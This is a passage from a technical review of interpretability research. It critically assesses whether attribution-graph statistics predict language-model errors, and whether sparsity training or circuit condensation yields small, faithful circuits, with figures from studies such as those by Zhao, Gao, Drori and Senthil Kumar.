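Most of the classifier's alarms would be false despite its high AUROC of 0.92, because wrong steps are so rare. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps too. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. The logic result is uncertain because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

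The alternatives included two probes of the model's activations, which scored only 0.53 to 0.56. On two of the three tasks, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything. These probes evidently found very little, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

### Which statistics mattered

On arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues retrained the classifier without each group of statistics in turn. Removing the topological statistics, which include the measures of hubs, lowered the AUROC least, from 0.92 to 0.91. It fell to 0.90 without the global statistics and to 0.88 without the node statistics.

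Concentration may still have contributed, since it also affects the other two groups. The number of nodes left after pruning measures concentration, because a concentrated graph needs fewer nodes to hold 80% of the influence. But this count was in the same group as the confidence measures, and nobody tested it separately.

Confidence can't explain the arithmetic result. Without the global statistics, the classifier had no direct measure of confidence but still did much better than the best confidence measure alone (0.90 against 0.76). Zhao and colleagues don't report this test for the other two tasks.

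The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, even though GSM8K's word problems are full of arithmetic. After training on logic, it scored 0.44 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. The best transfer was from logic to arithmetic, at 0.70. Training on all three tasks together gave 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, but only 0.65 on logic. So wrong computations don't seem to share a general shape, and anyone applying this method to a new kind of problem first needs labelled errors of that kind.

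In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 graphs of failures in mathematics, coding and following instructions. They also found no single structural measure that divided the graphs into clear types. The sample was small and contained no correct answers for comparison.

### Forecasting and detection

Most results in this section are about detecting errors rather than forecasting them, because the graph describes a computation that has already run. Detection can still be useful if it stops a wrong answer from reaching a user, but it can't show how the model would behave on an input it hasn't received.

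The graphs from before each step are a partial exception. Zhao and colleagues built them at the last token of the previous step, or of the question for the first step, before the model had written the step in question. The classifier could therefore forecast errors one step ahead, though only after the model had been run on the actual problem. It could predict that the next step would probably be wrong, but not what the model would write.

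Zhao and colleagues suggest that graphs taken after the step predict errors better because they contain the full trace of the faulty computation. The results on logic and arithmetic fit this explanation. On GSM8K, however, including the completed step didn't improve prediction, so the classifier may have detected steps that the model tends to get wrong rather than traces of the error itself.

Zhao and colleagues controlled for one kind of difficulty by comparing arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, and the graph classifier kept its advantage over the other methods. But steps within a problem also differ in difficulty. In GSM8K, an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step" counts as a correct step. A classifier that distinguishes such phrases from calculations will do better than chance without detecting any mistakes. A classifier given only a step's length,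 position and type would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Correcting two mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, mainly because a late-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

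In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9) and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 and answer −41.

These examples show that the features affected the answers. But the researchers chose what to change by looking at what the features represented, which is information the classifier doesn't receive. They also present only two successes, and don't say how often such corrections work or how often they would make a correct step wrong.

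### Errors with retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The model may answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. They used Llama-3 8B Instruct and summed the influence of all the features at each token, so each node in a graph was a token.

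They measured the longest path, the average degree, the density, two patterns of connection among three nodes, and the highest *PageRank*. A node has a high PageRank if many nodes point to it, especially nodes with a high PageRank themselves. The highest value in a graph therefore measures how dominant its biggest hub is.

Graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections, while graphs of wrong answers were more fragmented and more concentrated on a single hub. The results for Qwen3 8B were similar.

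*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) reports a much smaller difference in the same direction. The study compared 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers to questions about images. The most active feature had 5.3% of the total activation in hallucinated answers and 5.0% in correct ones. Judging by the reported entropy, activation was spread over the equivalent of about 41 equally active features for hallucinations and 42 for correct answers. A classifier that combined these measures with three others, including how far apart the connected tokens were, had an AUROC of 0.68.

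Neither finding contradicts the argument from hubs, because a wrong answer can be as predictable as a right one. But they suggest that concentration does not guarantee a correct answer, and may even be a sign of an error.

Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect wrong answers from the graphs. On average, it was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. That baseline is weak because it took whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability. A bias towards "yes" can make this rule useless, as in the previous section's example.

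They also tried to prevent errors, using 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and distracting documents. In early layers, they strengthened attention between the words of the question and weakened attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between question and answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers, but they had designed these changes after studying the same 667 questions. The result also doesn't show that hubs cause errors, because they changed which text the model attended to and did not directly test the effect of concentration.

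### Is it just length?

Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers on one dataset and 85% of the longest fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on answer length could rival complex hallucination detectors.

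An answer's length also affects its graph's statistics. PageRank scores add up to 1, so if every node in a graph is equally important, halving the number of nodes doubles the highest score. This makes a smaller graph look more concentrated even though no node has become a hub. Guo and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but they don't report matching them for length or difficulty. Their detector's input also showed which tokens belonged to the answer, so it could have learned to estimate the answer's length.

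Length alone probably doesn't explain all the findings. The graphs of right answers had lower PageRank scores and were denser. Larger size could explain the lower scores, but it should also have made the graphs less dense, unless each node had more connections.

A model's confidence does not always reveal its errors either. *PARALLAX* (2026) re-evaluated hallucination detectors and found that the probabilities models gave to their own words barely distinguished hallucinations from accurate answers, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 on two datasets. But several detectors that read internal activations were also close to chance, and only a few were consistently reliable.

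A fairer test of graph shape is whether it improves a detector that already has other information. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) tested this in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, using mathematical solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. In their graphs, nodes were tokens and edges were attention weights. They calculated the *curvature* of each edge, which compares the edge's strength with that of neighbouring edges. Curvature can reveal a weak link between well-connected tokens, which may be a local bottleneck.

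Adding curvature to four existing detectors improved the average score of each. The biggest gain was from 0.29 to 0.35, and the other three detectors gained between 0.005 and 0.021. A score of 1 means finding the first error in every wrong solution and raising no false alarms on correct ones. Adding simpler attention statistics, including concentration, raised the score of the detector that gained most from curvature only to 0.31. So the shape of the graph seems to add some information, and concentration adds less than curvature does. Text length might still explain some of the improvement, because an edge's curvature depends on how many neighbouring edges it has, and longer texts have more of them.

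### Small-world graphs

Graph statistics might also predict how good a model is overall. Many social networks are *small worlds*, in which a person's friends tend to know each other and yet a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two people. To measure this, let $C$ be the clustering of a graph (the share of a node's neighbours that are also connected to each other, averaged over all nodes) and let $E$ be its global efficiency (the average of 1 divided by the distance between two nodes). The small-world index compares both with random graphs whose nodes have the same degrees:

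$$SWI = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}.$$

A small-world graph needn't have any hubs, so small-world structure is different from concentration. It has more in common with modularity, since modular graphs also tend to be highly clustered.

*Looking Inside LLMs* applies this index to graphs of attention heads. The edges connect heads whose activity varies in similar ways across questions, so they aren't causal. The researchers compared seven checkpoints from the training of Pythia-6.9B on abstract puzzles. They measured performance by the loss on the correct answers (lower is better). These are the results for the harder of two sets of puzzles:

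| Training step | Loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 113,000 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The index rises as the loss falls, but so would anything else that increases steadily during training, and the training step alone would put the checkpoints in the same order. The sizes of the changes don't match well either. The loss improved most between steps 65,000 and 71,000, when the index rose by only 0.04. In the last 30,000 steps, the index rose by 0.19 while the loss hardly changed. If the published standard deviations are on the same scale as the averages, many of them are larger than the differences between checkpoints.

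The comparison across six Qwen and Llama models has a similar problem. Models with a higher index had a lower loss, but they were also larger. The index was 1.70 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.93 for the 1-billion-parameter model, and it also rose with size among the other four.

The index may also be a poor measure of short paths. The graphs keep the strongest 25% of possible edges. A directly connected pair contributes 1 to the average efficiency and any other pair contributes at most ½, so the average can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × ½ = 0.625. A random graph this dense normally comes close to that limit, so a real graph can't have a much higher efficiency. An index well above 1 must therefore come mostly from clustering.

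In Llama-3.2-3B, the most important heads tended to have connections concentrated in few communities. Of the most important quarter of heads, 89% had a below-median "bridge score" (the participation coefficient described earlier), compared with 37% of the rest. The researchers also removed 70% of the model's weights, which damaged its predictions of ordinary text less when they took the heads' connections into account than when they removed the same share everywhere. This is better evidence than the correlations that the graph contains useful information about the model. But it doesn't show that small-world structure improves reasoning, since any gentler way of removing weights might also preserve more of the original graph.

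Even if the link with performance is real, the index isn't much use for forecasting. To calculate it, the researchers had to run each model on hundreds of puzzles, and they could have used those runs to measure the model's performance directly.

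## Can training make circuits smaller and more concentrated?

The studies so far examined networks without changing them. If a network's circuits are too large or too scattered to understand, researchers can also train the network to use fewer connections. Partial knowledge of the circuits might then predict more of the network's behaviour, because less would remain unknown. But a small circuit is useful for prediction only if it describes a model that people care about, and the training may also make the model worse.

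### Early attempts at modularity

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tried to make small image classifiers more modular. They sorted the neurons into 12 groups $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$ and computed

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' weighted degrees. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves the group. A penalty during training pushed this share down. In networks that had also lost 90% of their weights to pruning, it fell from 59% to 46%, but accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

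Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but it's doubtful that it created modules. In the penalised networks, 74% of the weight was on connections between groups, compared with 68% when the researchers randomly shuffled the same weights. The penalty seems to have made the weights more uneven without arranging them into groups. Filan and colleagues also tried starting training from modular weights. This worked in simple networks but had little effect in convolutional ones, the usual design for images at the time.

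*Brain-inspired modular training* penalises long connections, which use energy and space in the brain. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) gave every neuron a position and trained the network with a penalty on each connection, equal to the weight's size times the connection's length. The algorithm also periodically swapped neurons within a layer if this shortened the connections. The resulting networks were sparse enough to read from a drawing. One that computed two unrelated formulas split into two separate halves.

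A network trained on modular addition (like adding hours on a clock) developed three modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so someone who understood only one module couldn't have predicted the answers. The method usually reduced performance only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, although errors on two of the formula tasks rose about eightfold and elevenfold from very low levels. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) later reported that the method made circuits sparser, better and faster to find, but only in a digit classifier.

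### Transformers with almost no weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a much harsher constraint to small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which created pressure against spreading one concept over many of them.

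They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a small unit, such as a single neuron or attention channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well.

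The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. But the four main components have 41 edges in total, and the other 32 lead to parts of the model that this explanation doesn't cover.

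Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict failures on new kinds of input. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. They found that one attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens. A second head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this is right, the model should close a nested list with only one bracket when the list is long enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens.

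The full model failed on long nested lists, as predicted from the circuit. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Since the circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, these results are good evidence that partial circuit knowledge can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But they cover only two weaknesses of one circuit, and Gao and colleagues don't say how often such predictions succeed.

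Weight sparsity removes edges without creating hubs, and a neuron with only a few connections can hardly be a hub by degree. Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that its advantage is leaving no interference weights, the accidental connections discussed in earlier sections that make weights hard to read. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

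They therefore also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense one. *Bridges* between the two models translate the activations at each layer from one to the other, and training rewards combinations of sparse and dense layers that give the same output as the dense model. In one test, the researchers changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar test with a colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. These two tests are the study's only evidence that a sparse circuit can describe the workings of a particular dense model.

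### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the search for a small circuit can also find one that the model doesn't use. Drori ran the search on a nonsensical task, outputting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

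Nodes also changed roles when the rest of the model was missing. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names, but in the full model it was positive for male names. Another circuit had lost the attention pattern that the full model uses to find the name, but it still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names.

These errors can lead to wrong predictions. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must continue it with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On these, a circuit can pick the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did the task well. When both people had the same gender, many of the 77 gave the right pronoun almost no probability,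 as the second rule would, while the full model gave it an average probability of 0.81.

Drori replaced missing activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Averages would also have made Drori's circuits much larger, with around 100 nodes just for matching a pronoun to a name. More generally, a commenter on the post suspects that a search in a large network can get almost any result from a few nodes by removing others whose effects cancel out. The commenter recommends testing a circuit by removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the other nodes. The bracket circuit looks better than Drori's because its predictions held in the full model.

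### What single weights do

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may also matter for other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They removed the weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python functions that would pick out such tokens. One weight mattered at the words "import" and "from".

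To test a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applied and measured how much of the damage this prevented:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight only where $f$ applies. Keeping the weight only where $f$ does *not* apply should prevent little of the damage. A description passed if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%, and if it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

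In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of nonzero weights had a description that passed reliably on new text, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on ordinary text. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter had one. So training for sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable description. The descriptions predict where a weight will matter, but not what the model will output there. The new text came from the same source as the old, so nobody knows whether the descriptions would hold on unfamiliar inputs.

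### Removing attention edges from a trained model

It is much cheaper to start from a model that already works. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave each attention edge (a connection through which one token reads from another) a gate that is either open or closed, depending on the two tokens. They then trained the model to solve

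$$\min \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

where $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$ and $\tau$ is a limit slightly above the original loss. While the loss is below the limit, training pushes harder to close gates.

In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of attention edges stayed open, which is roughly one or two edges per token in each head for a text of 512 tokens. The loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287, and results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the edges stayed open and the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501. The experiments didn't fully cover tasks that need dense or long-range attention, where one would expect the most damage.

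The remaining circuits were smaller. The sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges to account for 90% of the models' preference for the right answer. On a task that requires copying a letter, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the training and nine afterwards, and those nine had the clear attention pattern of induction heads. The training rewards only closed gates, but the drop in heads means that influence on this task also became more concentrated.

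Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of attribution graphs, which freeze attention and so don't show why a head attends where it does. Draye and colleagues built graphs for both versions of GPT-2 and traced which heads carry each edge between features. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse-attention model carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. With only five heads to examine, the researchers could check what made each one attend to "large".

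These circuits describe the altered model. Training also rewarded it for matching the original's output probabilities, but a model can produce the same outputs through different computations. The study doesn't test whether the nine copying heads do the same job in the original GPT-2.

The same idea can apply to the tools instead of the model. In an experimental type of cross-layer transcoder, training determines which earlier features each feature may depend on, and these possible connections are the same for every prompt. The original model doesn't change, so it loses no ability. In an early trial on Pythia-70M, many features and connections made sense, but a typical feature still had about 100 connections. Most features had stopped activating, and the transcoders reproduced the model poorly. They also took their attention patterns from the original model, so those patterns remained unexplained.

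### Condensing one behaviour at a time

The methods above simplify a whole model. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead trains a model to perform one chosen behaviour through as few edges as possible. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with between 2,041 edges in GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. Each prompt has an altered version with a different answer. For the IOI sentence about Ann and Tom, the second "Tom" might become "Mary". An open edge carries its normal activation, and a closed one carries its activation from the altered prompt. Node $r$ therefore receives

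$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde{a}_w\right]$$

where $a_w$ and $\tilde{a}_w$ are the outputs of an earlier node $w$ on the two prompts, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 if the edge is open and 0 if it is closed. The algorithm starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. **Rank.** It estimates the importance of each open edge with EAP-IG.
2. **Prune.** It closes the least important 30%.
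3. **Heal.** It trains a small set of added weights, the *adapter*, until the pruned graph gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original model. The original weights don't change.
4. **Accept or restore.** It keeps the cut if accuracy has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the model's perplexity on other text (a measure of prediction error) has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise it goes back to the last accepted version and tries a smaller cut.

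In the third step, the target is the original model's output rather than the correct answer, because otherwise the adapter could relearn the task through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar tested this on eight GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, using four behaviours: IOI, induction, subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet are") and filling in argument names in the documentation of a Python function. The baseline was the smallest circuit that EAP-IG could find in the unchanged, or *frozen*, model with at most the same loss of accuracy. Condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

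| Behaviour | Edges in condensed circuits | Average reduction | Accuracy of the intact model | After cutting the circuit | After cutting as many random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4–169 | 17.7× | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Induction | 3–404 | 18.2× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Agreement | 125–1,054 | 5.1× | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Documentation | 3–1,877 | 2.7× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The last three columns give the median accuracy of the adapted models. Cutting the circuit destroyed the behaviour, even with every other edge left open. (Accuracy can fall below chance because the cut edges carry information about the altered prompt's answer.) A condensed circuit is therefore close to a bottleneck for the chosen behaviour.

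Most of the reduction came from changing the weights. Without the healing step, the algorithm's circuits were 7.4 times larger on average. Healing without pruning didn't concentrate influence. The effect was specific to the chosen behaviour. After IOI was condensed, an ordinary search found an IOI circuit 16 times smaller than before, but circuits for the other three behaviours were typically the same size.

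### How small can a circuit get?

A three-edge circuit may still be complex, because the edge count excludes the computation inside the heads and MLP blocks. It also excludes the adapter, which changes weights throughout the model and adds 0.9–1.9% to its size in the cases examined. Some of the complexity may have moved from the edges into the nodes.

The number of edges also depends on the training method. Senthil Kumar tried training the gates and the adapter together, without the repeated rounds. This failed in 20 of the 32 combinations, because no circuit preserved both the behaviour and the model's general ability. But for IOI in GPT-2, it found a circuit with five edges, whereas condensation had stopped at 58. Both circuits passed the same accuracy and perplexity tests, so it's hard to treat the size of a trained circuit as a fact about the behaviour itself.

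Small circuits allow much more thorough checks. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every possible subset of their edges. Eleven needed every edge to work, but one with 12 edges would have worked with three.

Edges interacted even in the smallest circuits. Senthil Kumar cut every pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the damage with the sum from cutting each edge alone. Every circuit had at least one pair for which the two differed noticeably. In 87% of the strong interactions, cutting both edges did less damage than the sum. For example, if cutting one edge lowers the score by 4 and cutting another lowers it by 3, cutting both might lower it by 5. This often happens because the first cut has already removed most of the model's preference for the right answer. The argument from hubs relies on adding separate effects, which would give wrong totals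 here too. But a circuit of 13 edges has only 78 pairs, so a researcher can measure every pairwise interaction instead of assuming there are none.

### The original model or the altered one?

Condensation mostly kept edges that already mattered. All the edges in a typical condensed circuit were also in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model, compared with an expected 8% of the edges in a random set. Across all runs, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of new prompts.

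That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the original models rarely make mistakes on most of these tasks. They got 99.6% of the IOI prompts right, so someone who always predicted the correct name would match the model more often than the circuit did. The agreement task is a better test, since the models get about a quarter of its prompts wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment with larger nodes, the circuits gave the same answer as the original models on 74–95% of agreement prompts, while always predicting the correct verb would match the models on roughly 63–81%. The circuits therefore captured some of the models' mistakes, though in one model the circuit beat always predicting the correct verb by only about a percentage point.

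IOI in GPT-2 allows a closer comparison because earlier researchers had worked out the roles of 26 GPT-2 heads in this task. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 with known roles, while a frozen circuit of equal accuracy has 61 heads, 25 with known roles. Condensation dropped three of the eight backup heads, which mainly become active when other heads fail. Someone who knew only the condensed circuit could easily mispredict the effect of ablating part of the original model.

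Senthil Kumar also changed the signal that, according to the earlier research, the model uses to identify which name to avoid. The answer changed as expected in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but in only 64.5% in the original model, probably because information in the original also travels along edges that condensation removed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the original, since the condensed circuit is easier to predict partly because it is different.

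The altered models also lost some general ability. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven percentage points. The 5% limit didn't prevent this because the algorithm checked it on different text, half of which resembled the IOI and documentation tasks.

### Predicting the original model's errors

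Senthil Kumar then tested whether the condensed circuits could identify the prompts on which the original model makes mistakes. He measured how much higher or lower the circuit scored the correct answer than the alternatives on each prompt, and treated a low margin as a prediction that the original model would be wrong. Eleven combinations of model and behaviour had enough errors for this test, eight on agreement and three on induction.

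The median AUROC was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for frozen circuits cut down to the same number of edges. The condensed circuits did better in 10 of the 11 combinations. In the exception, the difference was 0.002.

But a frozen circuit cut down to that size may no longer work at all. When Senthil Kumar let the frozen circuits be as large as they needed to be, they predicted errors better than the condensed ones in every combination, with a median of 0.981. Part of this advantage is trivial, because in four combinations the frozen "circuit" was the entire model, which naturally predicts its own errors perfectly. The right-hand column leaves those four out:

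| Circuit | Median AUROC, all 11 combinations | Median AUROC, 7 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed | 0.894 | 0.829 |
| Frozen, same number of edges | 0.645 | 0.675 |
| Frozen, full size | 0.981 | 0.931 |

A few well-chosen edges can carry a lot of information about a model's mistakes, especially after training. In Gemma-3-4B, a condensed induction circuit with four edges scored 0.796, compared with 0.834 for a frozen one with 2,000 edges.

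This is still some way from forecasting errors in practice. Calculating the margin requires knowing the correct answer, because the margin compares it with the alternatives. The circuit also needs an altered version of every prompt to supply the activations for its closed edges. The predictions came from running the circuit, which doesn't require understanding what its edges do. The result therefore shows that a small part of a network can hold the relevant information, but not that a person who understood that part could make the same predictions. The test prompts also followed the same templates as the ones used to find the circuits.

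### Concentration without hubs

Influence was already fairly concentrated before this training. For IOI, the participation ratio was about 51 edges in GPT-2 and 1,018 in Qwen3-4B, or around 2.5% and 2.3% of all their edges. After condensation, the models could perform the same task with 58 and 135 edges respectively, so the larger model changed much more.

Fine-tuning on correct answers also concentrated influence somewhat, without trying to remove edges. It lowered the participation ratio to a median of 0.76 times its original value, and an ordinary search then found circuits about half as large as before. These circuits were still 4.7 times larger on average than condensed ones, and fine-tuning raised perplexity on other text by 37%. Senthil Kumar also tried three methods that learn from preferences or rewards. Two lowered the ratio, to 0.51 and 0.72 times its original value, and the third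 raised it to 1.88 times. But the method that lowered it to 0.51 made perplexity about 13 times as high, and the one that raised it ruined the model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how such methods affect a healthy model.

None of these figures shows whether condensation creates hubs. A typical IOI circuit had 38 edges among 28 nodes. Every node could have two or three edges, or one node could be connected to all the others, since that takes only 27 edges. When Senthil Kumar replaced the heads that feed the output with others from the same layers, accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits. Individual heads therefore matter, but they need not be hubs, because a head can be indispensable with a single outgoing edge.

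In 2025, the company Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling, a language-model architecture modelled on networks of neurons in the brain. Pathway reported that the connections between the model's artificial neurons became modular and heavy-tailed, with a few neurons far better connected than the rest. These neurons are hubs by degree, and they appeared without a procedure that removes edges until a behaviour is about to fail. But a well-connected neuron isn't necessarily influential, so a heavy tail doesn't show that a small circuit would be enough. Condensation, by contrast, gives good evidence of small circuits but little about hubs.

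## How do ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning change the structure?

Few of the models people use were trained to have small circuits. Developers pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples or with rewards. Each stage changes the weights, so a circuit found at one stage may not describe the model at the next.

Knowledge of a network's hubs can go out of date because training spreads influence across more nodes or changes which nodes are hubs. In the earlier worked example, spreading influence could reduce the ten known hubs' share of the variance from 90% to 50%, which would lower accuracy from 90% to 75%. If five of the hubs instead swapped roles with five small nodes, the ten known nodes would hold 45% of the variance and accuracy would fall to 73%. Influence would be as concentrated as before and the participation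 ratio would still be 12, so someone who tracked only concentration would not notice the swap.

### Changes during pretraining

Early evidence on pretraining was reassuring because performance stayed about the same even as attention heads changed functions. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name in IOI after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it.

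For IOI, Tigges and colleagues also worked out the steps of the algorithm and measured how much each step depended on the expected types of head. The dependence stayed high at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed. So someone who knew the algorithm could have kept predicting the answers, even though a list of the important heads would have become outdated. The researchers tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI and warned that harder tasks might behave differently. Circuit sizes also fluctuated, with no clear pattern.

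Later work looked at single neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in one Pythia model with a billion parameters and ten smaller ones that differ in their random seed. All of them learned the task within 2% of training. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject ("keys" in "the keys to the cabinet") and counted how many they needed:

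$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(\text{Nec}_k, \text{Suff}_k) \ge 50\%\}.$$

$\text{Nec}_k$ is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the top $k$ neurons are set to their average values. $\text{Suff}_k$ measures how far the preference moves towards the other verb when those neurons are set to their values from the sentence with "key".

In most of the models, $k_{50}$, the smallest number of neurons that carry half of the effect, fell after the behaviour had settled. Yao and colleagues call this sparsification, but $k_{50}$ measures concentration. In the largest model, it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose substantially. The set's membership was more stable than its size, as 18 of the largest model's 21 neurons at step 18,000 were still in the set at the end of training.

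Meanwhile, the attention heads carrying information from subject to verb changed. Two heads did this early on and a different one did it later, with many of the same neurons now working through the new head. By the end, 18 neurons and one head captured most of the effect, including on other kinds of sentence and on Wikipedia text. Studying this model early would therefore have correctly identified many of the neurons used later, but not the head.

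Even when a model concentrates a task in a few parts, different prompts may use different parts. Li and Subramani found that reuse across prompts declined during pretraining in OLMo-2-1B.

A part can also stay important but reverse its effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines heads that detect repeated tokens in OLMo-2 7B. On prompts where each label appears only once, disabling these heads early in pretraining made the model more likely to answer with a label, but disabling them in the fully trained model made it less likely to do so.

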